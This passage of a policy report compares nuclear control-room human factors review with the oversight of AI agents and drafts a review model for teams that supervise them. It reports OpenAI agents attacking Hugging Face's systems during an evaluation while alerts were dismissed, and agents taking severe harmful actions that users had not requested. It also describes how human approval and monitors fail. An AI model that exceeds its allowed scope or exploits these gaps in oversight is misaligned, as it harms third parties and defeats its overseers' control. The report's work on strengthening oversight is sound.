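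For changes to human actions, reviewers use NUREG-1764, *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (2007). A plant might, for example, want an operator to start a pump that used to start automatically. Reviewers estimate how much the change adds to the plant's risk, and how much the risk would rise if the operator failed. They also consider qualitative factors, such as how difficult the action is, and then assign it to one of three levels:

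- **Level I (high risk):** reviewers apply most of the elements of NUREG-0711.
- **Level II (moderate risk):** reviewers carry out a shorter review, mainly of the task, the interface, the procedures and the training.
- **Level III (low risk):** reviewers confirm that the action belongs at this level and normally stop there.

The feed-and-bleed example shows why reviewers need both estimates. Suppose automatic equipment starts feed and bleed and fails 1 time in 1,000, and the owner wants to give the job to the crew, which would fail 1 time in 100. The plant loses all feedwater 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ times a year. The change therefore raises the frequency of core damage in this sequence from 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ a year, an increase of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The NRC's general guidance on risk-informed changes treats an increase below 10⁻⁶ a year as very small.

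But the increase is small only because the analysts assumed that crews succeed 99 times in 100. If crews failed 1 time in 10, the increase would be 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, and if they always failed, the plant's total core damage frequency would be about 21 times higher. A reviewer who looked only at the first estimate could give this action the lightest review, even though the safety of the change depends on the crew.

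### A tailored plan for an unfamiliar reactor

The criteria in NUREG-0711 were written with large water-cooled reactors in mind. Some proposed reactors would run for years without maintenance, have a simple panel instead of a control room, or need no operators on site. In March 2026 the NRC completed interim guidance, DRO-ISG-2023-03, which gives reviewers five steps for tailoring a review plan to a particular design.

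The guidance is for applications under Part 53, the new licensing framework. Staff can also use it under Parts 50 and 52 for small or non-water-cooled reactors, and when an applicant proposes an alternative to NUREG-0711. A tailored plan is not always shorter. In a 2023 draft, the NRC expected a plan for a conventional large reactor to look much like an ordinary chapter 18 review.

Two illustrative designs show how the steps work. The first is a small water-cooled reactor whose crew must start feed and bleed within 30 minutes of losing feedwater. The second is a small gas-cooled reactor that shuts itself down if it overheats. Air flowing naturally through four ducts then carries away the heat, and any two of the ducts are enough to do this. One operator monitors four of these reactors from a centre 200 kilometres away.

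#### Step 1: Characterise the plant

The reviewer begins with the applicant's concept of operations, which covers the plant's goals, the roles of people and automation, staffing and training, normal operation, emergencies, maintenance and modifications, and tests and inspections. The reviewer also records the results of the safety analyses, the human actions important to safety, the human factors work done or planned, and any requirement the design does not meet.

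The NRC added a separate heading for tests and inspections to its earlier model of a concept of operations, to make clear that a concept of operations must cover them. Tests and inspections matter more in a passive plant, where people may do little during an accident but still have to keep the safety systems ready.

For the water-cooled reactor, the reviewer would record the 30-minute limit and the instruments the crew relies on. For the gas-cooled reactor, the record would include the remote operator and the staff who inspect the air ducts.

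#### Step 2: Choose targets

The reviewer next picks out the aspects of the design that may need review, using the same three considerations as chapter 18. The reviewer must include any exemption the applicant requests, whatever its risk.

Feed and bleed is an obvious target in the water-cooled design because of its risk. Remote monitoring of four reactors is a target in the gas-cooled design because of uncertainty, since few people have experience with it. If the applicant used Part 52 instead of Part 53, it would also need an exemption from the minimum number of licensed operators, and the exemption would be a target too.

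The duct inspections are easier to overlook. Suppose inspectors cover each duct while they work on it and forget to remove the cover 1 time in 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, the inspectors will leave three or more of the four ducts blocked about 4 times in a billion rounds of inspections. But the same team inspects all four ducts on the same day. If forgetting one cover makes them 50% likely to forget the next, they will leave at least three ducts blocked about once in 2,000 rounds. The reactor needs no operator action in an accident, but its cooling still depends on inspectors having removed the covers.

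#### Step 3: Choose which of the applicant's activities to review

For each target, the reviewer selects the human factors activities that matter most to it, such as task analysis or crew tests. Applicants do not have to do every activity in NUREG-0711, so the reviewer must also judge whether the ones they did are enough to support the design.

Every review of an operating or combined licence under Part 53 covers three activities, unless the underlying requirements do not apply:

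- the analysis of functions and their allocation to people or equipment
- the staffing plan
- the identification of important human actions

The third applies even if the applicant reports that there are no such actions. In that case, the reviewer checks whether the applicant's methods were good enough to find any. For the gas-cooled reactor, the reviewer asks whether the analysts considered errors in maintenance and inspection, and whether they treated repeated errors as independent.

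#### Step 4: Choose the standards

The reviewer decides which guidance to apply to each review target. If the NRC has already endorsed the standard the applicant used, the reviewer can focus on whether the applicant followed it. Otherwise, the reviewer must first judge the standard itself.

Existing NRC guidance may cover a feature but rest on assumptions that do not hold for the new plant. For example, NUREG-0700 has detailed guidelines for displays, but a reviewer could not assume that they are adequate for one person watching four distant reactors. Reviewers can fill such gaps with industry standards, such as an Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers standard on computer-based procedures.

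#### Step 5: Assemble the plan

Finally, the reviewer removes overlapping items, checks that those left are enough to support a safety finding, and decides whether to read documents or watch the work being done. The plan also sets out the staff and dates needed. Managers approve it, and reviewers need a justification for any substantial change. Part of the plan for each design might look like this:

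| Design | Target | Activities reviewed | Main guidance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled | Starting feed and bleed in 30 minutes | Task analysis and crew tests | NUREG-0711 | Check the time estimates and watch the tests |
| Water-cooled | Steam generator level displays | Interface design | NUREG-0700 | Examine the style guide and a sample of screens |
| Gas-cooled | The claim that no human action is important | Function allocation and the search for important actions | NUREG-0711 and Part 53 | Audit the analyses |
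| Gas-cooled | Duct inspections | Task analysis and procedures | NUREG-0711 | Examine the procedures and watch an inspection on a mock-up |
| Gas-cooled | One operator for four reactors | Operating experience and staffing tests | NUREG-0711, NUREG-1791 and industry standards | Watch a test in which two reactors have problems at once |

The reviewer starts gathering information before the application arrives and completes the first version of the plan while deciding whether to accept the application for review. This gives the applicant an early chance to supply missing material. But the guidance leaves much to judgement, so two reviewers could choose different targets for the same plant. An applicant under NUREG-0711 can better predict what the staff will ask for.

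### What Part 53 requires

In a 2019 law, Congress ordered a new licensing framework by the end of 2027 (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The NRC published the final rule, Part 53, in the Federal Register on 30 March 2026 and corrected errors in it on 13 April (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors; Correction*, 2026). The rule took effect on 29 April. It is optional, so companies can still apply under Parts 50 and 52 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, 2026).

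The main human factors requirements are in section 53.730 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*. The older rule requires a control room that reflects state-of-the-art human factors principles, while section 53.730 applies those principles wherever people support safety or emergency functions. For the gas-cooled reactor, that includes the air ducts.

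Section 53.730 also keeps several requirements that came out of Three Mile Island, including direct indication of valve position and automatic indication of bypassed safety systems. Operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are working. The applicant must provide a concept of operations, a function analysis and allocation, a programme for using operating experience, a staffing plan, and training and examination programmes.

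The section does not mention integrated system validation. A reviewer who wants crew tests has to justify them under the general requirement for state-of-the-art principles or as support for the staffing plan. This gives applicants more freedom but leaves the reviewer with less to rely on if an applicant argues that crew tests are unnecessary.

Part 53 lets the applicant propose a crew, whereas 10 CFR 50.54(m) sets minimum crew sizes in a table. Once the NRC approves the staffing plan, the owner must maintain that crew. The plan must explain how people on shift can get engineering help in all plant conditions. The engineer who provides it must know the plant and have either a suitable degree or a professional engineer's licence. This keeps part of the shift technical adviser's role without requiring an adviser on every shift.

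### Plants that do not need licensed individuals

Part 53 divides plants into two classes. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can deal with accidents without human help, and every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility". To qualify as self-reliant, a design must pass five tests in section 53.800 of the Code of Federal Regulations:

1. The plant meets its safety criteria without relying on people to limit the effects of an event.
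2. The risk assessment reaches the same conclusion.
3. The function allocation does not rely on people for any function required for safety.
4. Credible human errors cannot disable the safety features, and equipment failures cannot credibly create a need for manual operation.
5. Defence in depth does not depend on any important human action.

The fourth test is the hardest for the gas-cooled reactor to meet. The applicant would have to show that forgotten covers could not block the ducts, perhaps by designing covers that fall off when the inspection hatch closes, since the rule allows engineered protection of this kind. NuScale's twelve-module plant has two important human actions, so it would probably not qualify unless the company could show that neither the risk assessment nor defence in depth relied on them.

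A plant's class determines how its operators get their licences. *Generally licensed reactor operators*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, grants a licence to anyone whose job at a self-reliant plant may involve the controls, so these operators do not apply to the NRC individually.

| | Interaction-dependent plant | Self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The NRC issues one to each operator | The regulation grants one to everyone in the relevant jobs |
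| Duration | Six years, renewable | No fixed term |
| Initial examination | The NRC approves each examination in advance | The NRC approves the examination programme |
| Repeat examination | At least every 24 months | At an interval set in the approved programme |
| Waiving an examination | The NRC decides | The plant's owner decides, under the approved programme |
| Staffing plan | Human factors analyses must support the numbers, positions and qualifications | There must be enough operators to monitor the reactors continually and keep someone responsible at all times |

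Generally licensed operators still need training, including practice on the plant or a simulator. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* requires anyone who fails a repeat examination to stop operating until they have had any necessary remedial training and passed a retake. The owner reports operators' names to the NRC every year, and the NRC can suspend an individual's licence. The owner must also ensure that the design still passes the five tests. A modification that created an important human action would therefore affect the operators' licences as well as the equipment.

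Part 53 also changes what operators must do during normal running. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, a plant can adjust its output automatically in response to outside signals, provided an operator, an automatic protection system or an automated control system can immediately refuse an unsafe demand. A designer who automates the refusal still has to decide how the operator would notice if the system accepted an unsafe demand.

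### What the executive order has changed

Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Its effects on control rooms have so far been mostly indirect. For example, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) is a final rule that responds to the order, but it concerns licensing hearings. Part 53 affects staffing more, but it originated in the 2019 law. The NRC proposed a rewrite of Parts 50 and 52 in July 2026, but the existing control room rule and minimum crew sizes will remain the same unless the agency adopts changes to them.

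The deadline could still affect human factors reviews. Under the interim guidance, a reviewer must schedule any crew tests early enough to watch them and use the results. If the review lasts 18 months and the applicant plans its tests for two months after it ends, the NRC has to decide from the test plan, without the results. Westinghouse's AP1000 shows the risk, since crews failed some test scenarios after the NRC had certified the design.

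The order also calls for cutting the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum and reserving its reviews for "novel or noteworthy" issues, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The committee's experts advise the Commission independently of the staff. Part 53 no longer requires the NRC to send the committee renewals of design certifications or manufacturing licences. The first reactor with no important human actions would probably still count as novel, but the committee is less likely to see later designs that reuse the same reasoning, even if their maintenance or staffing is different.

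### The dispute over smaller reviews

Supporters of reform argue that rules for large reactors make companies pay for work that adds little safety. K&L Gates explains that a company that wants a smaller crew has to ask for an exemption under Part 50 or 52, but can base the crew on analysis under Part 53. The NRC accepts much of the reformers' argument, and acknowledges in its interim guidance that using NUREG-0711 without substantial changes could lead to reviews out of proportion to the lower risk expected from advanced reactors. Such reviews could also miss what is unusual about the designs. For the gas-cooled reactor, months of testing how quickly operators respond to an accident would reveal little, because the reactor does not need them to respond.

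The human factors case for a full review is that the elements support each other and, as the NRC argued in 1994, many problems arise early in design. A reviewer who skips the task analysis and looks only at finished screens may notice a missing display but not the mistaken assumption that led designers to omit it. A small crew may also struggle more than a large one with the sudden peaks in demand that NRC specialists expect in advanced reactors, even when the crew's actions are not essential to safety.

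Using risk to set the size of a review is also circular, because the analysis that ranks human actions may be wrong, and a light review is less likely to reveal the mistake. In the Halden study, for example, some analysts greatly underestimated the hardest actions. If an applicant made such an error and dropped the action from the list, a plan based on that list could leave out the crew test that would have exposed the problem.

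The interim guidance partly answers this objection by treating uncertainty as a reason for review and by requiring a check on any claim that no human actions are important. Whether that is enough depends on the evidence for the claim. If physical tests show that two ducts can cool the reactor, the reviewer has good reason to leave out tests of emergency response. If the claim also depends on an estimate that inspectors rarely forget a cover, the reviewer should keep the task analysis and procedures for inspections, and ask what happens if the estimate is wrong.

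### Evidence on time, cost and safety

Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC expects Part 53 to reduce the need for exemptions, which could lower licensing costs and shorten timelines over the long term. The forecast covers the whole framework, so it does not show how much a smaller human factors review would save. The law firm warns that applicants could lose the expected savings if they start their risk assessments late. Reducing the review also moves some work to the applicant, which must first prove that human actions are unimportant.

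The AP1000 gives some idea of how long the process can take when tests find problems. More than two years passed between Westinghouse's first report of its crew test results and the retest in early 2018. That time included redesigning the interface and training new crews, so the NRC did not cause all of the delay.

The AP1000 case is also evidence that crew tests can find serious problems and lead to corrections. It does not show how much safer the plant became, because there was no comparable AP1000 designed without the NRC's review model. NuScale's trials tested a smaller crew and the Halden study tested predictions of human error, so neither measured the effect of NUREG-0711.

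Core damage accidents are too rare to show how much review a plant needs. If 100 reactors each had a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, one such accident would be expected every 1,000 years. Even if the review model halved that frequency, nobody could detect the difference during the plants' lifetimes. Researchers could more realistically have two teams design an interface for the same plant, one using the full model and the other a reduced version, and compare how crews perform with each in a simulator. Repeating this with several pairs of teams, to allow for differences in the teams' skill, would give a direct estimate of how much crew performance suffers when a review leaves out an element.

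## What operators of AI systems do now, and what is required of them

The NRC can scale a review down because it starts from a full model. AI operators, the people whose job is to direct, supervise or stop an AI system in use, have no such model. Many supervise agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

Most of the current rules and evidence concern three posts:

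| Post | The work | Who sets the rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User approving an agent's actions | Reads the commands or plans an agent proposes and allows or refuses them | The agent's maker, through its default settings, and the user's employer |
| Overseer at a deploying company | Checks the output of a system that ranks job applicants, for example, and can overrule it | The employer, until the EU's duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 |
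| Developer staff | Respond to alerts about the company's own agents and decide whether to stop them | Mainly the company itself |

The user's job is changing fastest. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, originally asked the user for approval before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, an automated classifier screens each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

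The user therefore moves from approving actions to monitoring them and taking over, as reactor operators do when designers automate a control. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* shows the same shift among users who chose it themselves. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more. In three months, the longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

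### What EU law requires for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* puts the first duty on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, a compliance summary, overseers must be able to:

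- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation
- interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation and stop it

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer (the organisation using the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep logs for at least six months and notify the provider of risks, according to INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

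None of these duties applies yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* keeps the oversight requirement. A coding agent is not normally a high-risk system, so these articles will usually not cover a user who approves its commands, even after 2027.

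The EU AI Act's *Article 14* specifies how many people are needed for oversight in only one case. If a system identifies someone from biometric data at a distance, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. The article allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

How much the second person adds depends on whether the two people check "separately". Suppose each checker accepts a false match 20% of the time. If they work independently, both would accept it 4% of the time. If the second checker knows the first one's answer and is 60% likely to repeat the mistake, both would accept it 12% of the time.

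European standards may settle some of what the articles leave open. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting standards to support the Act, including one on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. Much would therefore depend on whether the standard requires trials with real overseers or only a stop button and instructions. Spain's national AI supervisor, AESIA, has also written a guideline on Article 14.

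### What developers' staff have to do

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. Independent auditing was contested, and California's legislature removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. None of the three laws sets a time limit for staff to notice and stop a misbehaving agent.

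On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. How useful it is as evidence about AI operators will depend on whether the auditors test how staff respond or only read the companies' procedures.

The most specific rules come from a developer. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes rules for staff who respond when its monitoring system flags an agent:

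- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
- The most severe alerts page someone at any hour of the day or night, and that person can end the experiment.
- If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the company's safeguards are adequate, under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A board committee oversees the company's safety practices.

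### Having oversight and showing that it works

Almost all of these rules require an organisation to have oversight, and very few require it to show that the people involved perform well:

| Rule | What must exist | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | A design that people can oversee effectively | "Effectively" implies a standard, but the article sets no measure or pass mark |
| Article 26 | Competent, trained people with authority and support | No required test of how well they detect errors |
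| OpenAI's response rules | Monitoring, on-call staff and authority to pause | Time limits, but no required success rate |
| White House accord | Internal controls and a board committee | An external auditor, without legal force |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence in its technical documentation rules, which require the provider to assess what oversight measures its system needs. A provider could do this thoroughly without measuring how often an overseer catches a mistake.

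Deployers may offer even less. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked about human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show that someone holds the post, and training records can show that they attended a course. The reactor equivalent of the chart would be the staffing table, and the NRC would still expect to see crews succeed in a simulator.

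### How often people stop a dangerous command

The most direct test of user approval comes from Claude Code, where users approve 97% of permission requests (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). This alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer could approve 99.9% of requests.

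Anthropic therefore measured detection directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, run in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with a 95% range of about 12% to 16%. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

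Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. If human and machine errors were independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they refused only six. The testers did worst on the commands that the classifier missed, which is where a second check would help most.

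The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command, and people who click through quickly will reach their fiftieth request sooner. Some of the drop could therefore come from differences between testers.

Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product, and nobody else has repeated it. The testers had no code of their own to protect, so developers working on real projects might be more careful. The article also gives no false alarm rate for the study, and a classifier could block most dangerous commands just by blocking a large share of all commands. Even so, detection would have to be several times better in real work than in the study to be considered reliable.

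Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The evidence is weaker because an AI model graded the harm and because users chose their own mode, so those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

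Many users have reduced the checking themselves. About half have written rules that let certain commands run without a request for approval, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. A company could require human approval while its developers' settings remove most of the approvals.

### Reviewing code as the volume grows

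Code review gives people more time and context than a permission request does. A developer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before it joins the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies code review at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

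By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. Their number had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The reviews changed as well:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
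| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These shares and the growth in volume give rough counts. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 in the later one. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work in total. But the number that no human had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The company did not see an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. The lost human reviews may have been catching few serious defects, or automated review may have caught them instead. He and colleagues are cautious because their measures miss many defects, security incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Their design cannot show what would have happened if human review had stayed at 89%.

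The case is a single company with unlimited AI budgets, but open-source projects show a related pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories for AI research and development. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by another person, and the median rate for those with such signs was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests it came from a small number of very active people. Among the heaviest users of automation, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the agents arrived, so AI accounts for at most part of the group's low rate.

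People may also review less than the records suggest. Duma and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that when people did take part, they were often steering the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. An auditor who counted every human comment as a review would overestimate how much checking took place.

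### How long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents

The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, tested the third post. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an evaluation, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
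| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to take an affected internal service offline. |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume. |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face takes place. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A third alert starts a new investigation. |
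| 20 July | OpenAI links the incident to its own agents, informs Hugging Face and begins containment. |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also dates the start of the attack to 11 July. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, eight days before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation, so the account of what staff knew and did comes only from the company.

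By the NRC's time comparison for important human actions, staff had about two days, if the time available runs from the start of the attack to its end. They needed nine days to recognise what was happening, so the time margin was about minus seven days.

But if the available time is measured from the first alert, staff had 14 days before the attack began. They investigated the alert without stopping the evaluation, and a faster alarm would not have changed that decision. Most of the Halden crews with faulty level readings also had enough time but recognised too late that they needed to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

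The company says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. If notification took 30 minutes and the decision another 30, at least 23 hours would remain. This estimate comes from running the monitor on a known incident, and it assumes people would follow the new rule.

That rule is an improvement because it makes pausing the default, but its weak point is the term "false positive". On 27 June, responders correctly traced the alert to an evaluation. Another team could do the same and then call the alert a false positive because the activity had an innocent explanation. The rule would work better if it listed the facts staff must establish before they let an agent continue.

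### Thirty thousand agents and an unknown number of people

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic has not published how many people supervise them, so the ratio of agents to people is unknown. The equivalent ratio for a reactor crew would be among the first things a reviewer asked about.

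The company does describe how it monitors its agents. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human each week.

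Close supervision of every agent would take a very large staff. NuScale's approved plan has three licensed operators for twelve reactors, and at that ratio 30,000 agents would need 7,500 people on shift. By comparison, ten people could handle fifty cases a week if each took a full day to investigate. Employees also supervise the agents they start. In an earlier survey by Anthropic, most staff said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work to Claude, the company's AI model.

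The published figures do not show how many serious cases are among the 99,950 flagged transcripts that no human sees each week. Anthropic could estimate this by having people read a random sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 is serious, they would have to read 2,995 transcripts and find no serious cases. Even that result would be consistent with almost 100 missed serious cases a week, about twice the number of transcripts that reach a human now.

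Reading on that scale is hard. METR and its collaborators had about 1,300 very long transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### False assurance or a workable safeguard

Critics of oversight requirements can use most of this evidence to argue that a requirement could be worse than none. A person who refuses one dangerous command in seven still leaves a record of human approval for the other six. The organisation can use that record to show a regulator that it had oversight, and to blame the person when something goes wrong. Because the record looks the same whether or not anyone read the request, it may also discourage spending on safeguards that work better.

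*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The paper contrasts this with the view that people must remain accountable and take part at every step of a review.

The evidence does not support removing people from oversight. Anthropic compared its classifier with testers who had to read every request, a job few people could do well. In its real sessions, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject a plan because of taste rather than danger, so the 39% is not a detection rate for dangerous plans, but it does show that people engage with decisions that are infrequent and large enough to matter. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to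 production systems.

The case for oversight requirements is that organisations can change the conditions that make overseers fail. They can send people fewer, more important decisions, show them what a command would affect, and make stopping the default when nobody is sure. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and decide in advance which changes may go through without review. Each of these measures can also be tested. Anthropic's experiment needed only a planted command and a record of who refused it, and an employer could run the same test on its own staff every few months.

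A regulator could use the word "effectively" in Article 14 to ask for such results. If it accepts an organisational chart instead, the critics will probably be right. The strongest objection to relying on tests is that planted errors resemble problems somebody has already imagined, whereas the responders at OpenAI faced one nobody had seen before. The NRC addresses this difficulty by asking for crew tests with misleading instruments and incomplete procedures. An equivalent test for developer staff would include an alert with a plausible innocent explanation.

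## Drafting an equivalent review model for AI operators

An employer can test its staff by planting a dangerous command and counting how many of them refuse it, but no current rule for AI oversight specifies how many commands to plant or what score is good enough. A review model like NUREG-0711 would have to specify both and include criteria for the design work that comes before the test.

### Proposals to borrow from nuclear practice

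Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many of them concern weapons, treaties or international agencies. A newer group deals with safety regulation inside a country, and proposes to borrow:

- "affirmative safety", under which developers must show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance
- a single outside body with a clear mandate, modelled partly on the NRC
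- systems for reporting and investigating incidents
- liability rules that make one company responsible for an accident and require it to carry insurance

Hatz's account of this group does not mention control rooms or human factors review. Two works from August 2026 deal more directly with the operator's job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the work of overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities it requires. They want developers to build interfaces that help people track what agents are doing, and employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend limits on each reviewer's workload and tests with planted errors, but leave each organisation to set its own limits.

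Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is software and so hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it also helps to learn that a nuclear practice will not work for AI. Most of these criticisms matter more for treaties than for the design of a supervisor's screen. Hatz also lists the speed of AI development as a difference, and that does affect human factors review.

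Anyone who writes an equivalent for AI now also has far less experience to draw on than the NRC had, and should expect to revise it often. According to *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), many of the nuclear sector's regulatory approaches stem from accidents such as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The first edition of NUREG-0711 appeared 15 years after Three Mile Island.

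### A draft for one team

The draft below is original to this report. No regulator has issued or endorsed it, and its numbers are illustrative unless the text names a source.

The draft review model covers only the team that supervises a developer's coding agents, which have internet access. The agents write and test code, install software and use the developer's servers. An automated monitor screens their actions and sends doubtful ones to the team. For each of these referrals, called escalations, a reviewer on the team can approve the action, refuse it or stop the agent.

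| Element | What the developer submits | Acceptance criterion | Does the evidence exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme management | A plan showing who supervises the fleet and who can halt it | The team can stop any agent without asking the project that runs it | Yes, in company rules and reporting lines |
| Experience review | Incidents, near misses and staff interviews | Each relevant failure has led to a design change or remains an open issue | Partly. Public reports favour dramatic failures |
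| Function allocation | A level of automation for each kind of agent action | No safeguard depends on a person acting faster than people can | Partly. The time in which agents can do harm is mostly unmeasured |
| Task analysis | What a reviewer must know, decide and do for each kind of escalation | A qualified reviewer from outside the project can decide using the information provided | Little |
| Staffing and qualifications | A workload calculation and a shift plan | Reviewing takes up no more than 60% of anyone's time | Little. Anthropic publishes its fleet's size but not the team's |
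| Important human actions | Every human action that the safety argument relies on | People can detect and stop the problem before harm occurs, with a justified margin | Partly, from incident timelines |
| Interface design | Alerts, displays and stop controls | The display confirms that agents have actually stopped | Designs exist, but few tests of them |
| Procedures | Steps for judging an alert, and for stopping and restarting agents | An unexplained alert leads to a pause by a fixed deadline | Partly. OpenAI has such a deadline |
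| Training | A course, exercises and each person's results | Everyone passes a set of planted events before their first shift | Little |
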